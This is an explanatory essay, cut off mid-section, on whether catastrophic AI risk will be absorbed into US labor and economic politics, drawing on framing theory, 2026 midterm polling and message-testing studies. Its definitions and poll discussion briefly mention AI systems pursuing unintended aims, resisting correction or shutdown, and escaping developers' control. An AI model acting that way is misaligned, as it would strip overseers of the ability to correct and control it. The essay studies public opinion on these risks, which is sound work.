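# Will catastrophic AI risk be absorbed into labor and economic politics?

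## What it would mean for AI risk to be absorbed into economic politics

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence, through human misuse or its own actions, causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Economic politics is the contest over jobs, wages, prices and the power of large companies. A cause is absorbed when voters, reporters and politicians come to treat it as part of a larger, older conflict rather than as a separate issue. At the end of 2026, it is unclear whether this is happening to catastrophic AI risk in the United States, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether to welcome it.

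The answer matters because the remedies differ. People who fear a catastrophe mostly ask for testing of AI models before release, licenses for developers, incident reporting, security rules, and limits on development. People who fear for their livelihoods ask for measures such as public reporting of AI layoffs, limits on automated management, retraining, and taxes or payments that share the gains. Requiring a company to test whether its model can help someone build a bioweapon does nothing for an unemployed paralegal, and taxing AI profits does not keep an AI system under control. If one worry comes to shape how most people think about AI as a whole, politicians will have strong reasons to address it and weak reasons to address the others.

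The November 2026 midterm elections made this less hypothetical. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, helped shape several key races. Democrats won control of Congress, and well-funded groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. A vote against a data center is in some sense a vote about AI, but it need not be motivated by concern about extinction.

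### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic AI risk covers two kinds of scenario. In one, a person uses an AI system to do something terrible, such as designing an unusually deadly disease or disabling a power grid. In the other, a capable system causes harm nobody intended because it pursues aims its developers did not mean to give it, and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human survival or involves the permanent loss of human control over the future. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. In political argument, "extinction" often stands for the whole subject, but a voter who is not worried about extinction may still be alarmed by bioweapons.

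Researchers and philosophers had discussed these dangers for years before they reached a wide public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers held that the world should treat preventing human extinction by AI as "a global priority," along with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The organizers kept the statement short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to a preamble that appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks,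 the center's director, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are." Hendrycks also sent journalists a list of ways such harm could occur, including AI-made bioweapons, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*.

Two features of the sentence matter for what followed. It grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which set AI risk apart from ordinary economic issues such as wages and prices. It also assigned no blame and proposed no remedy, so company heads and their critics could both sign it.

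### Framing and salience

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes and remedies stand out over others. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account, in which a frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the Cold War, in which the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was support for the other side.

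The same scheme works for AI. Suppose a company releases a model that can do a programmer's work for a week without help. In a jobs frame, the problem is lost livelihoods, the cause is employers cutting costs, the fault is greed, and the remedy is a tax or a rule about layoffs. In a catastrophe frame, the problem is that the model can also break into computer networks, the cause is a race between laboratories, the fault is recklessness, and the remedy is testing before release. Both descriptions can be accurate, but each omits the other's remedy, and Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. The 2023 statement defined a problem but included almost nothing about cause, fault or remedy, leaving others to supply them.

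Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how strong the effect can be. Participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when they described the same option as letting 400 die.

*Framing Theory* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) models a person's attitude to something as A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …, where each v is how well the thing scores on one consideration, each w is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to one. A frame can change the total by shifting the weights, even if every v stays the same. To use invented numbers, suppose a voter scores a licensing law at 5 for its effect on catastrophe and 0 for its effect on jobs. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 3. If jobs become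 the leading concern and the weights shift to 0.2 and 0.8, the total falls to 1, though the voter's beliefs about the danger haven't changed. Support for the safety agenda could fall in this way without anyone arguing against it.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is different from how worried they say they are. (Entman used the word more narrowly, for how noticeable or memorable a piece of information is to an audience.) At a *Newsweek* event after the midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. People were concerned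 about AI, but its salience was tiny, at least by Buchanan's measure. In another survey, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited corruption or the cost of living. Both figures can be right, because a voter may count AI as a major factor and still care more about something else.

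*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents. In every demographic group, warnings about jobs and children were the most effective at mobilizing people, and warnings about existential risk were the least. Extinction also ranked last in the Social Change Lab's trial of 3,467 British adults, described in the post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Results like these give advocates a reason to talk about something other than extinction, which is one way absorption could begin within the safety movement.

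### Conflicts that compete

One worry about AI could displace another because political conflicts compete with each other. E. E. Schattschneider made the classic case for this in "The Displacement of Conflicts," the fourth chapter of *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He drew the electorate as a circle with a line across it. If the line turns, the fight is about something else, different people find themselves on the same side, and a new majority wins. To open a fight along the new line, leaders must play down the old one, because they cannot keep their old allies while recruiting their old enemies. On this view, politics is largely a contest over which conflict takes precedence, and the greatest danger to a cause, greater than any direct attack, is a bigger and perhaps irrelevant quarrel that draws the public away. Schattschneider's example was the 1890s, when American politicians revived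 hostility between North and South and so split the western farmers of the Populist movement from the southern ones.

The argument depends on some conflicts being more intense than others. The sociologist E. A. Ross had held that many crossing conflicts calm a society because each gets in the way of the others, except where their lines coincide and they reinforce one another. Schattschneider (1957) replied in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address given three years before the book, that some conflicts are much more intense and push out the rest: "What they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less." But Ross's exception is important for AI, because if the division between those who fear catastrophe and those who don't matches the division between workers and AI companies, the two causes may strengthen each other.

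The political divide over catastrophic AI risk currently matches the divide over corporate power in some places but not in others. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups that spent money on the midterms, distinguishes an AI Safety faction, which wants binding rules on the leading laboratories because advanced AI could be catastrophic, from AI Populists, who object to who controls the technology. Both opposed the network financed by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. But the safety faction's main network drew $40 million from Anthropic, an AI developer, while the populists want to make AI-industry money politically toxic. Anthropic's money and the teachers' unions behind the populists can be on the same side if the dividing issue is catastrophic risk, but not if it is corporate power.

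Schattschneider thought a conflict becomes dominant when it is intense, visible and easily attached to existing quarrels. Job loss appears to meet all three conditions. Anton Leicht argued in his 2025 essay *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that labor issues "tend to swallow any issue they become a part of" because people notice when they or their neighbors lose work, they vote on it, and every major party has pro-jobs messages ready. He expected the first question at press conferences on AI to be about employment instead of China or safety, and noted that reporters had already kept returning to jobs at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion computing project. His forecast is plausible, but it is based on one press conference.

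### Three forms of absorption

Absorption could take three forms, with quite different consequences for the safety agenda.

**Displacement** is the simplest form of absorption, in which catastrophic risk drops out of view. It would usually happen through crowding out, where attention to one concern reduces attention to another. Reporters could stop asking about catastrophic risk, and lawmakers could spend their limited time on other issues, without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

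**Bundling** keeps the safety measures but puts them inside an economic program, so that supporters of each part back the whole. In the arithmetic above, if the licensing law came with help for displaced workers and the same voter scored it at 3 on jobs, the total under the new weights would rise from 1 to 3.4, higher than where it began. The drawback is that if the program fails, the safety measures fail with it. Leicht's 2026 essay *Seductive Salience* gives the example of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose wing of the Democratic Party took up the case for AI safety and produced a bill. Leicht thinks they would have turned against AI anyway, because doing so fits their wider case against corporate power, and that the bill's prospects depend more on what Americans think of democratic socialism than on anything technical. Leicht also considers the bill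 badly designed, and says broad coalitions are better at stopping things than at writing precise rules. That judgment rests on a belief that safety regulation needs unusual precision. Leicht grants that someone who puts the odds of disaster very high may take whatever progress is available.

**Substitution** is harder to spot. In Entman's terms, people still define the problem as catastrophic AI risk, but economic remedies replace safety ones. (Schattschneider used "substitution" more broadly, for the replacement of one whole conflict by another.) *AI populism's warning shots* describes AI populists as seeing the technology as something billionaires push on an unwilling public in order to lay people off and watch them. That view would make substitution easy, because someone who holds it would see a tax on the billionaires as an answer to AI, whether or not it made any system safer.

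The table gives one sign of each form in each of three places.

| Form | In polls | In bills | In coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Fewer people mention catastrophe when a pollster asks, without a list of answers, what worries them about AI | Congress passes AI laws on work and prices while bills on testing and licensing get no hearing | Donors and volunteers leave groups that work on catastrophe for groups that work on jobs |
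| Bundling | Support for safety testing comes to split along the same party lines as support for taxing corporations | Sponsors put safety rules and worker protections or payments into a single bill | Unions and safety groups negotiate a joint program and endorse it together |
| Substitution | Worry about catastrophe holds steady while the remedies people choose are economic | Sponsors invoke loss of control in a bill's preamble and write binding sections only on jobs or costs | Groups that call themselves pro-safety drop testing and licensing from their demands |

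All of these signs need a baseline. Evidence of displacement would be a poll figure that falls over time, since a low figure in a single poll may only show that few people ever worried about catastrophic risk. Labels can also mislead. The tracker of campaign spending that Gage used counts both the safety faction and the populists as "pro-safety," so a rise in that total could mean more money for testing laws or only more anger at technology companies. Committee names can mislead in the same way, as the safety faction's committee for supporting Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy.

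Poll wording creates a similar problem. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the *Newsweek* audience that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control." He was describing people who wondered who would benefit from a fast-changing economy, but an AI researcher might think of a system that its makers cannot shut down. A survey that asked about "losing control" to AI could record both as the same fear. If economic worries replaced fear of catastrophe, the results could then look like steady support for the safety agenda.

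Economic politics may not take hold of AI in the way Leicht expects. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which found widespread pessimism about AI and work and substantial demand for government action. Seeing competing political narratives about AI's economic effects moved people's policy views in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action, which was measured partly through petitions on Change.org. Support for the more extreme petitions also fell. A survey experiment cannot reproduce a wave of actual layoffs, and the result may not hold after one. But it is a reason to doubt that the conflict over AI and jobs is already intense enough to absorb the debate over catastrophic risk.

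## What people fear from AI and what moves their votes

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet the 1% figure from Cygnal, Brent Buchanan's firm, suggests that AI drove almost no votes in the November midterms. The two numbers are compatible because some polls ask whether a harm is likely or how worried people are, while others ask which worry comes first or what decided a vote. Someone who fears extinction when a pollster raises it may never mention AI when explaining a vote.

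Wording affects the answers even when surveys ask simply whether AI is good or bad. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, but many people choose a middle answer when one is available. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 52% thought AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% thought it does more harm, and 9% thought it does more good. Quinnipiac reported no middle answer in September, and 53% expected more harm in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good. More of the people who choose the middle answer seem to lean positive than negative, though Quinnipiac asked specifically about daily life.

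### How likely people think the harms are

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup also found a majority, and so did two polls in March, one by Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and one for Fox News that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together.

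| Poll | Sample | Period asked about | Expect fewer jobs | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in McClain and Park | 3,488 adults, June 22–28, 2026 | 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | 10 years | 79% | 73% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, March 19–23, 2026 | None stated | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, March 20–23, 2026 | 5 years | 59% | None given |

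The share has risen in every poll that has an earlier result for comparison, most steeply in Quinnipiac's. Gallup's 10-year question drew a higher figure than Pew's 20-year one, so the length of the period does not explain the differences between pollsters. The choice of answers may explain some of them, since Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14% did.

Far fewer people worry about losing their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of the 800 employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Fox News found 31% of employed voters worried that they would lose their jobs within five years, unchanged since November. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, put the figure at 41% of the employed, but its question also covered losing hours. Leicht's argument that labor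 issues absorb others depends on people noticing losses close to home, and in these polls roughly three to four workers in ten see the threat as personal.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between May 29 and June 3, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is less than half the share who expect job losses. The 27% is consistent with Quinnipiac's 73%, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would call it unlikely and might still be very concerned.

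### How worried people are

Questions about worry produce high numbers, which depend heavily on wording. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI systems that could "potentially" threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. In early 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported answers to a more demanding question, whether a technology, not necessarily AI, *will* cause the end of the human race. On that question, 14% were very concerned and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. The 32-point gap between the two totals reflects a different verb, the mention of AI and several months of news, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Advocates who cite the 73% as the share of Americans who expect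 AI to end humanity are misreading it.

Worry about AI in general is also widespread. Fox News found 66% of voters extremely or very concerned in March, up from 56% in 2023, and Quinnipiac found 80% of adults very or somewhat concerned in the same month. For years, Pew has asked people whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. Between 2024 and 2026, this general measure hardly moved, while the share expecting job losses rose by seven points. This is mild evidence that jobs are becoming a larger part of how Americans think about AI, though Pew asked people whether they expected job losses, not how much they worried about them.

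On weapons, pollsters have mostly asked about approval. Quinnipiac found in March that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, while people split 45% to 44% on AI surveillance for security purposes. The Fox News poll, taken in the fifth week of the conflict with Iran, found that nearly two-thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, and 93% thought a human should make the final decision on any strike that could kill people. About four in ten were comfortable with autonomous weapons, so roughly three in ten must have been comfortable with them and still wanted a human to decide. Many of these people were probably picturing something short of full autonomy. The results are also about how armies behave, so they are a poor guide to how much people fear a terrorist using AI to make a disease.

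Alongside this worry, the public supports several kinds of government action. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the polling center AP-NORC ran from September 24 to 28. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. These results count against substitution, in which people would keep fearing catastrophe but ask only for economic remedies. The evidence is weak, though, because respondents could support every measure without giving anything up.

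### Which worry comes first

When a poll asks people to choose their leading concern, the result depends heavily on the options listed. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named the risk of blackouts, and 21% named job loss. The two electricity options together drew 53% of the answers. Without them, job loss would have led the answers Draeger reported, and a headline writer could fairly have called jobs the public's main worry about AI.

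In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern, by 52% to 33%. Catastrophic AI risk includes both, but the measures against them differ in part. Security rules that keep a dangerous model away from criminals do little about a model that its own developers cannot control. If public concern settles on misuse, measures against loss of control could lose support even while worry about catastrophe stays high.

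AI as a whole ranks low among political issues. In the Fox News poll, nine other issues drew more concern, including inflation (86%), health care (81%), gas prices (80%) and unemployment (73%). AI tied with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb. A presentation by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year, but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous twelve months.

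In Jain's figures, fear of AI is loosely connected to how highly voters rank it as an issue. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. While 27% thought extinction from AI likely, 25% thought so without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. If the belief had no bearing on priorities, the expected overlap would be 27% of 6%, or 1.6%. So people who think AI will probably end humanity appear hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. This estimate is rough, because with rounding the true overlap could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%.

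### Differences by age, party and country

Young adults' views of AI have changed fastest. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47% and the national average stayed flat. Over the same two years, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose 12 points, to 73%. Gallup recorded a 13-point rise in one year, to 75%.

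The evidence that young people have become more pessimistic about jobs is stronger than the evidence that they are now the most pessimistic age group. Quinnipiac found that they were the most pessimistic, with 81% of Generation Z (adults born since 1997) expecting fewer opportunities, against 57% of the oldest respondents. But Pew found them about as pessimistic as other adults under 65, and Gallup found them less pessimistic than people aged 45 to 59, 84% of whom expected losses. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,064 adults in mid-May, also found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect a reduction in jobs. Mills reported that younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just starting.

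Democrats worry more than Republicans on nearly every measure, though the gap varies with the subject. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
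| Uncomfortable or opposed to AI in general: "very concerned" (Quinnipiac University, March) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, early 2026) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
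| Comfortable with autonomous weapons (Fox News, March) | 27% | 52% | 25 |

Democrats and Republicans are furthest apart on autonomous weapons and closest on the end of the human race, although YouGov's question about human extinction covered any technology, not just AI. They also agree on some remedies. Labow found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers. In the Fox News poll, at least nine in ten on each side wanted a human to make the final decision on a lethal strike. A party split would be a sign of bundling, but none had appeared on human control by the autumn of 2026.

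Pessimism about AI and work extends beyond the United States, since Battiston and colleagues' sample included Germans and Italians. Their experiment dealt with AI's economic effects, so it cannot show whether Europeans fear job losses more than loss of control.

### Why so few votes turn on AI

Buchanan's 1% is limited evidence because Mills gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a similar result from another poll. The firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, and 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an obvious interest in a low number, though Cygnal's figure for AI was even lower.

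In NBC's exit poll, a much higher share of voters, 56%, called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The poll let voters rate each issue separately, and 90% said the same of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement.

TrueDot ran an experiment to measure how the way a question is asked affects the answers. It randomly split its sample in half and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only of people who said yes. Of that whole half, 33% reported an influence, so giving people an easy chance to say no lowered the share by 24 points. Lundry attributes the drop to people's willingness to give almost anything some credit when a pollster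 asks how much it mattered.

A voter can therefore be very worried about AI and still give it little weight when voting. In Chong and Druckman's terms, a question about worry measures how badly a voter rates AI, and a question about the vote measures how much weight the voter gives that rating. A voter may think a candidate's position on AI is dangerous but give it a weight of 0.01 because rent and medical bills take up the rest. Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates to act on a worry, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

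Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that voters also give AI's dangers little weight because the dangers stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. They noted that voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, and that the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already greatest.

Cygnal's 1% covers every reason for caring about AI, including layoffs, so few voters named AI as their deciding issue even because of job losses. The low figures therefore do not show that jobs have displaced catastrophe in voters' minds. Some worry about AI may also be recorded under other issues. Someone who fears that AI will raise the electricity bill or take a daughter's first job may well answer "the cost of living" or "the economy" when a pollster offers a list. If economic politics had already absorbed much of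 the worry about AI, few people would name AI and many would name prices, which is what the polls show. The polls would look the same if most people simply gave AI little thought. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask people who named the economy whether AI had anything to do with it.

AI may not remain a low-salience issue. Jain compared it with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, when polls showed that ending the right to abortion would be unpopular but gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs asked what would raise the salience of AI in the same way and said, "What I worry about is the answer to that question is a crisis." If so, the political effect would depend heavily on the kind of crisis. A wave of layoffs would make job loss, which most Americans already fear, more salient, while an AI-assisted attack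 or a system that escaped its developers' control would do the same for catastrophic risk, which people report fearing when asked but seldom vote on.

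## Whether one fear about AI crowds out another

Polls show that many Americans fear both job losses and extinction from AI, but they cannot show whether one fear weakens the other. If it does, a run of news about layoffs would lower public concern about catastrophe as well as drawing journalists' and Congress's attention away from it. If the fears reinforce each other, the same news would make people more willing to believe warnings about loss of control, and safety advocates would have less reason to worry about the jobs debate.

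### Limited worry and spreading worry

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) applied the psychological idea of a "finite pool of worry" to climate change. Drawing on earlier work by Linville and Fischer, Weber argued that when people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry."

Weber's main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers, who planned a season's crops twice, the second time with a forecast of unfavorable La Niña weather. In both rounds they rated their worry about politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices from 0 to 10. The forecast raised their worry about climate. Their worry about politics fell, although nothing about politics had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about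 climate, with correlations of about −0.5. Weber saw a similar pattern in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when fear of terrorism seemed to lower concern about the environment and civil liberties.

The rival hypothesis is affect generalization, in which worry about one threat spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both hypotheses, calls the evidence mixed, and adds that people under acute pressure may deliberately rank a slow danger below an urgent one. In the same way, a worker who has just lost a job may set aside the risk of extinction from AI for a while without thinking it any less likely.

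Worry about one AI danger may spill over to another more than worry about politics spills over to the weather, because the AI dangers share a source. Someone who learns that a model can do a lawyer's work also learns something about how capable such models are, and may distrust the company that built it over both job losses and catastrophic risk.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test than the farm experiment. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Of its four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

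This is good evidence against a strict limit on how much people can worry, but it may not carry over to AI. Earlier research found that the 2008 recession weakened concern about climate change, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate may since have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Fear of extinction by AI reached a wide public only in 2023, so it may be closer to climate concern in 2008 than in 2020.

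### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Critics had complained that talk of extinction from AI draws the public's attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

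In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated harms on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

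The table shows the effects of reading headlines about existential threats. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values under 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
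| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The one sizable drop was in the expected impact of present harms, and it narrowly missed significance in May and did not reappear in June. The other six estimates for present harms were positive, which weakly suggests spillover, but only one was significant after the correction. Participants thought present harms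 were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read.

In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems." The qualifier "automatically" is appropriate because participants answered immediately after reading a few headlines, and months of news coverage could affect them differently.

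The bigger difficulty is that the main analysis estimates how warnings about extinction affect worry about present harms, whereas absorption would require news about jobs to lower worry about extinction. The two effects may differ, because worry about present harms was already high and may be hard to reduce, while belief in extinction risk was weaker and might fall more easily. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, and one group read only about present harms, so someone could estimate the reverse effect. But those harms included bias and misinformation as well as job losses, so the estimate would not isolate the effect of fear about jobs.

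### What a ranking of messages can show

The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, is not evidence of crowding out, even though jobs ranked first and existential risk last. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

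This method is called best-worst scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst. Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Bioweapons | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Extinction | 1 | 6 | −5 |

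The scores add up to zero because every choice adds a point to one message and takes a point from another. If news of layoffs persuades the one person who picked extinction as best to pick jobs instead, the score for jobs rises to +5 and the score for extinction falls to −6, even though that person may be as afraid of extinction as before. If everyone became twice as worried about all four dangers, the table would not change. Forced choices are therefore useful for ranking messages, but not for measuring whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another.

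The test is informative as a ranking of messages. Messages about children did nearly as well as those about jobs, and their scores varied least with wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. World events may have raised those scores, according to the paper. Since such weapons are one form of catastrophic AI risk, the public's weak response applies more to extinction than to catastrophic risk as a whole. Extinction messages came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

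Three messages per theme is a small sample. One mental-health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for its theme. Respondents picked the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. A better-worded message about extinction might also have scored higher, although theme mattered more than style in the study.

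They are also campaigners, which gives them a stake in the result. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, and in the paper they recommend using everyday harms to build support for rules that would also guard against catastrophe. But they say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find those warnings ineffective. They attribute the finding partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to the difficulty of relating to a danger nobody has experienced, and they concede that no experiment has tested these explanations on AI.

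Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about work but seldom connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore outperform other messages and still prompt little action. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues found that stories about AI's economic effects made people less willing to act.

Seismic concluded from an earlier survey that most people see AI less as a separate problem than as one of several forces making life harder and less stable. In June 2025 it questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

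One group the survey identified, which Seismic calls World Guardians, worried about several AI dangers at once. Of these people, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in warfare and 49% about it replacing human relationships. They also worried more than average about climate change, but did not feel that their own jobs were especially at risk. In focus groups, members of another group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, described their fears about work as part of a wider loss of control. Spillover would produce this kind of overlap, but Seismic singled out both groups partly because they were unusually concerned about AI, so some of the overlap comes from how it chose them.

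In August 2025, news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot set off a surge in Google searches for "AI suicide." Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time, though far less. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the smaller rise as a by-product of the larger one. If they are right, this is another hint that a story about a present harm can briefly draw attention toward extinction instead of away from it.

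### What an hour of argument can do

Headlines and one-sentence messages are a weak test of an argument that takes time to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

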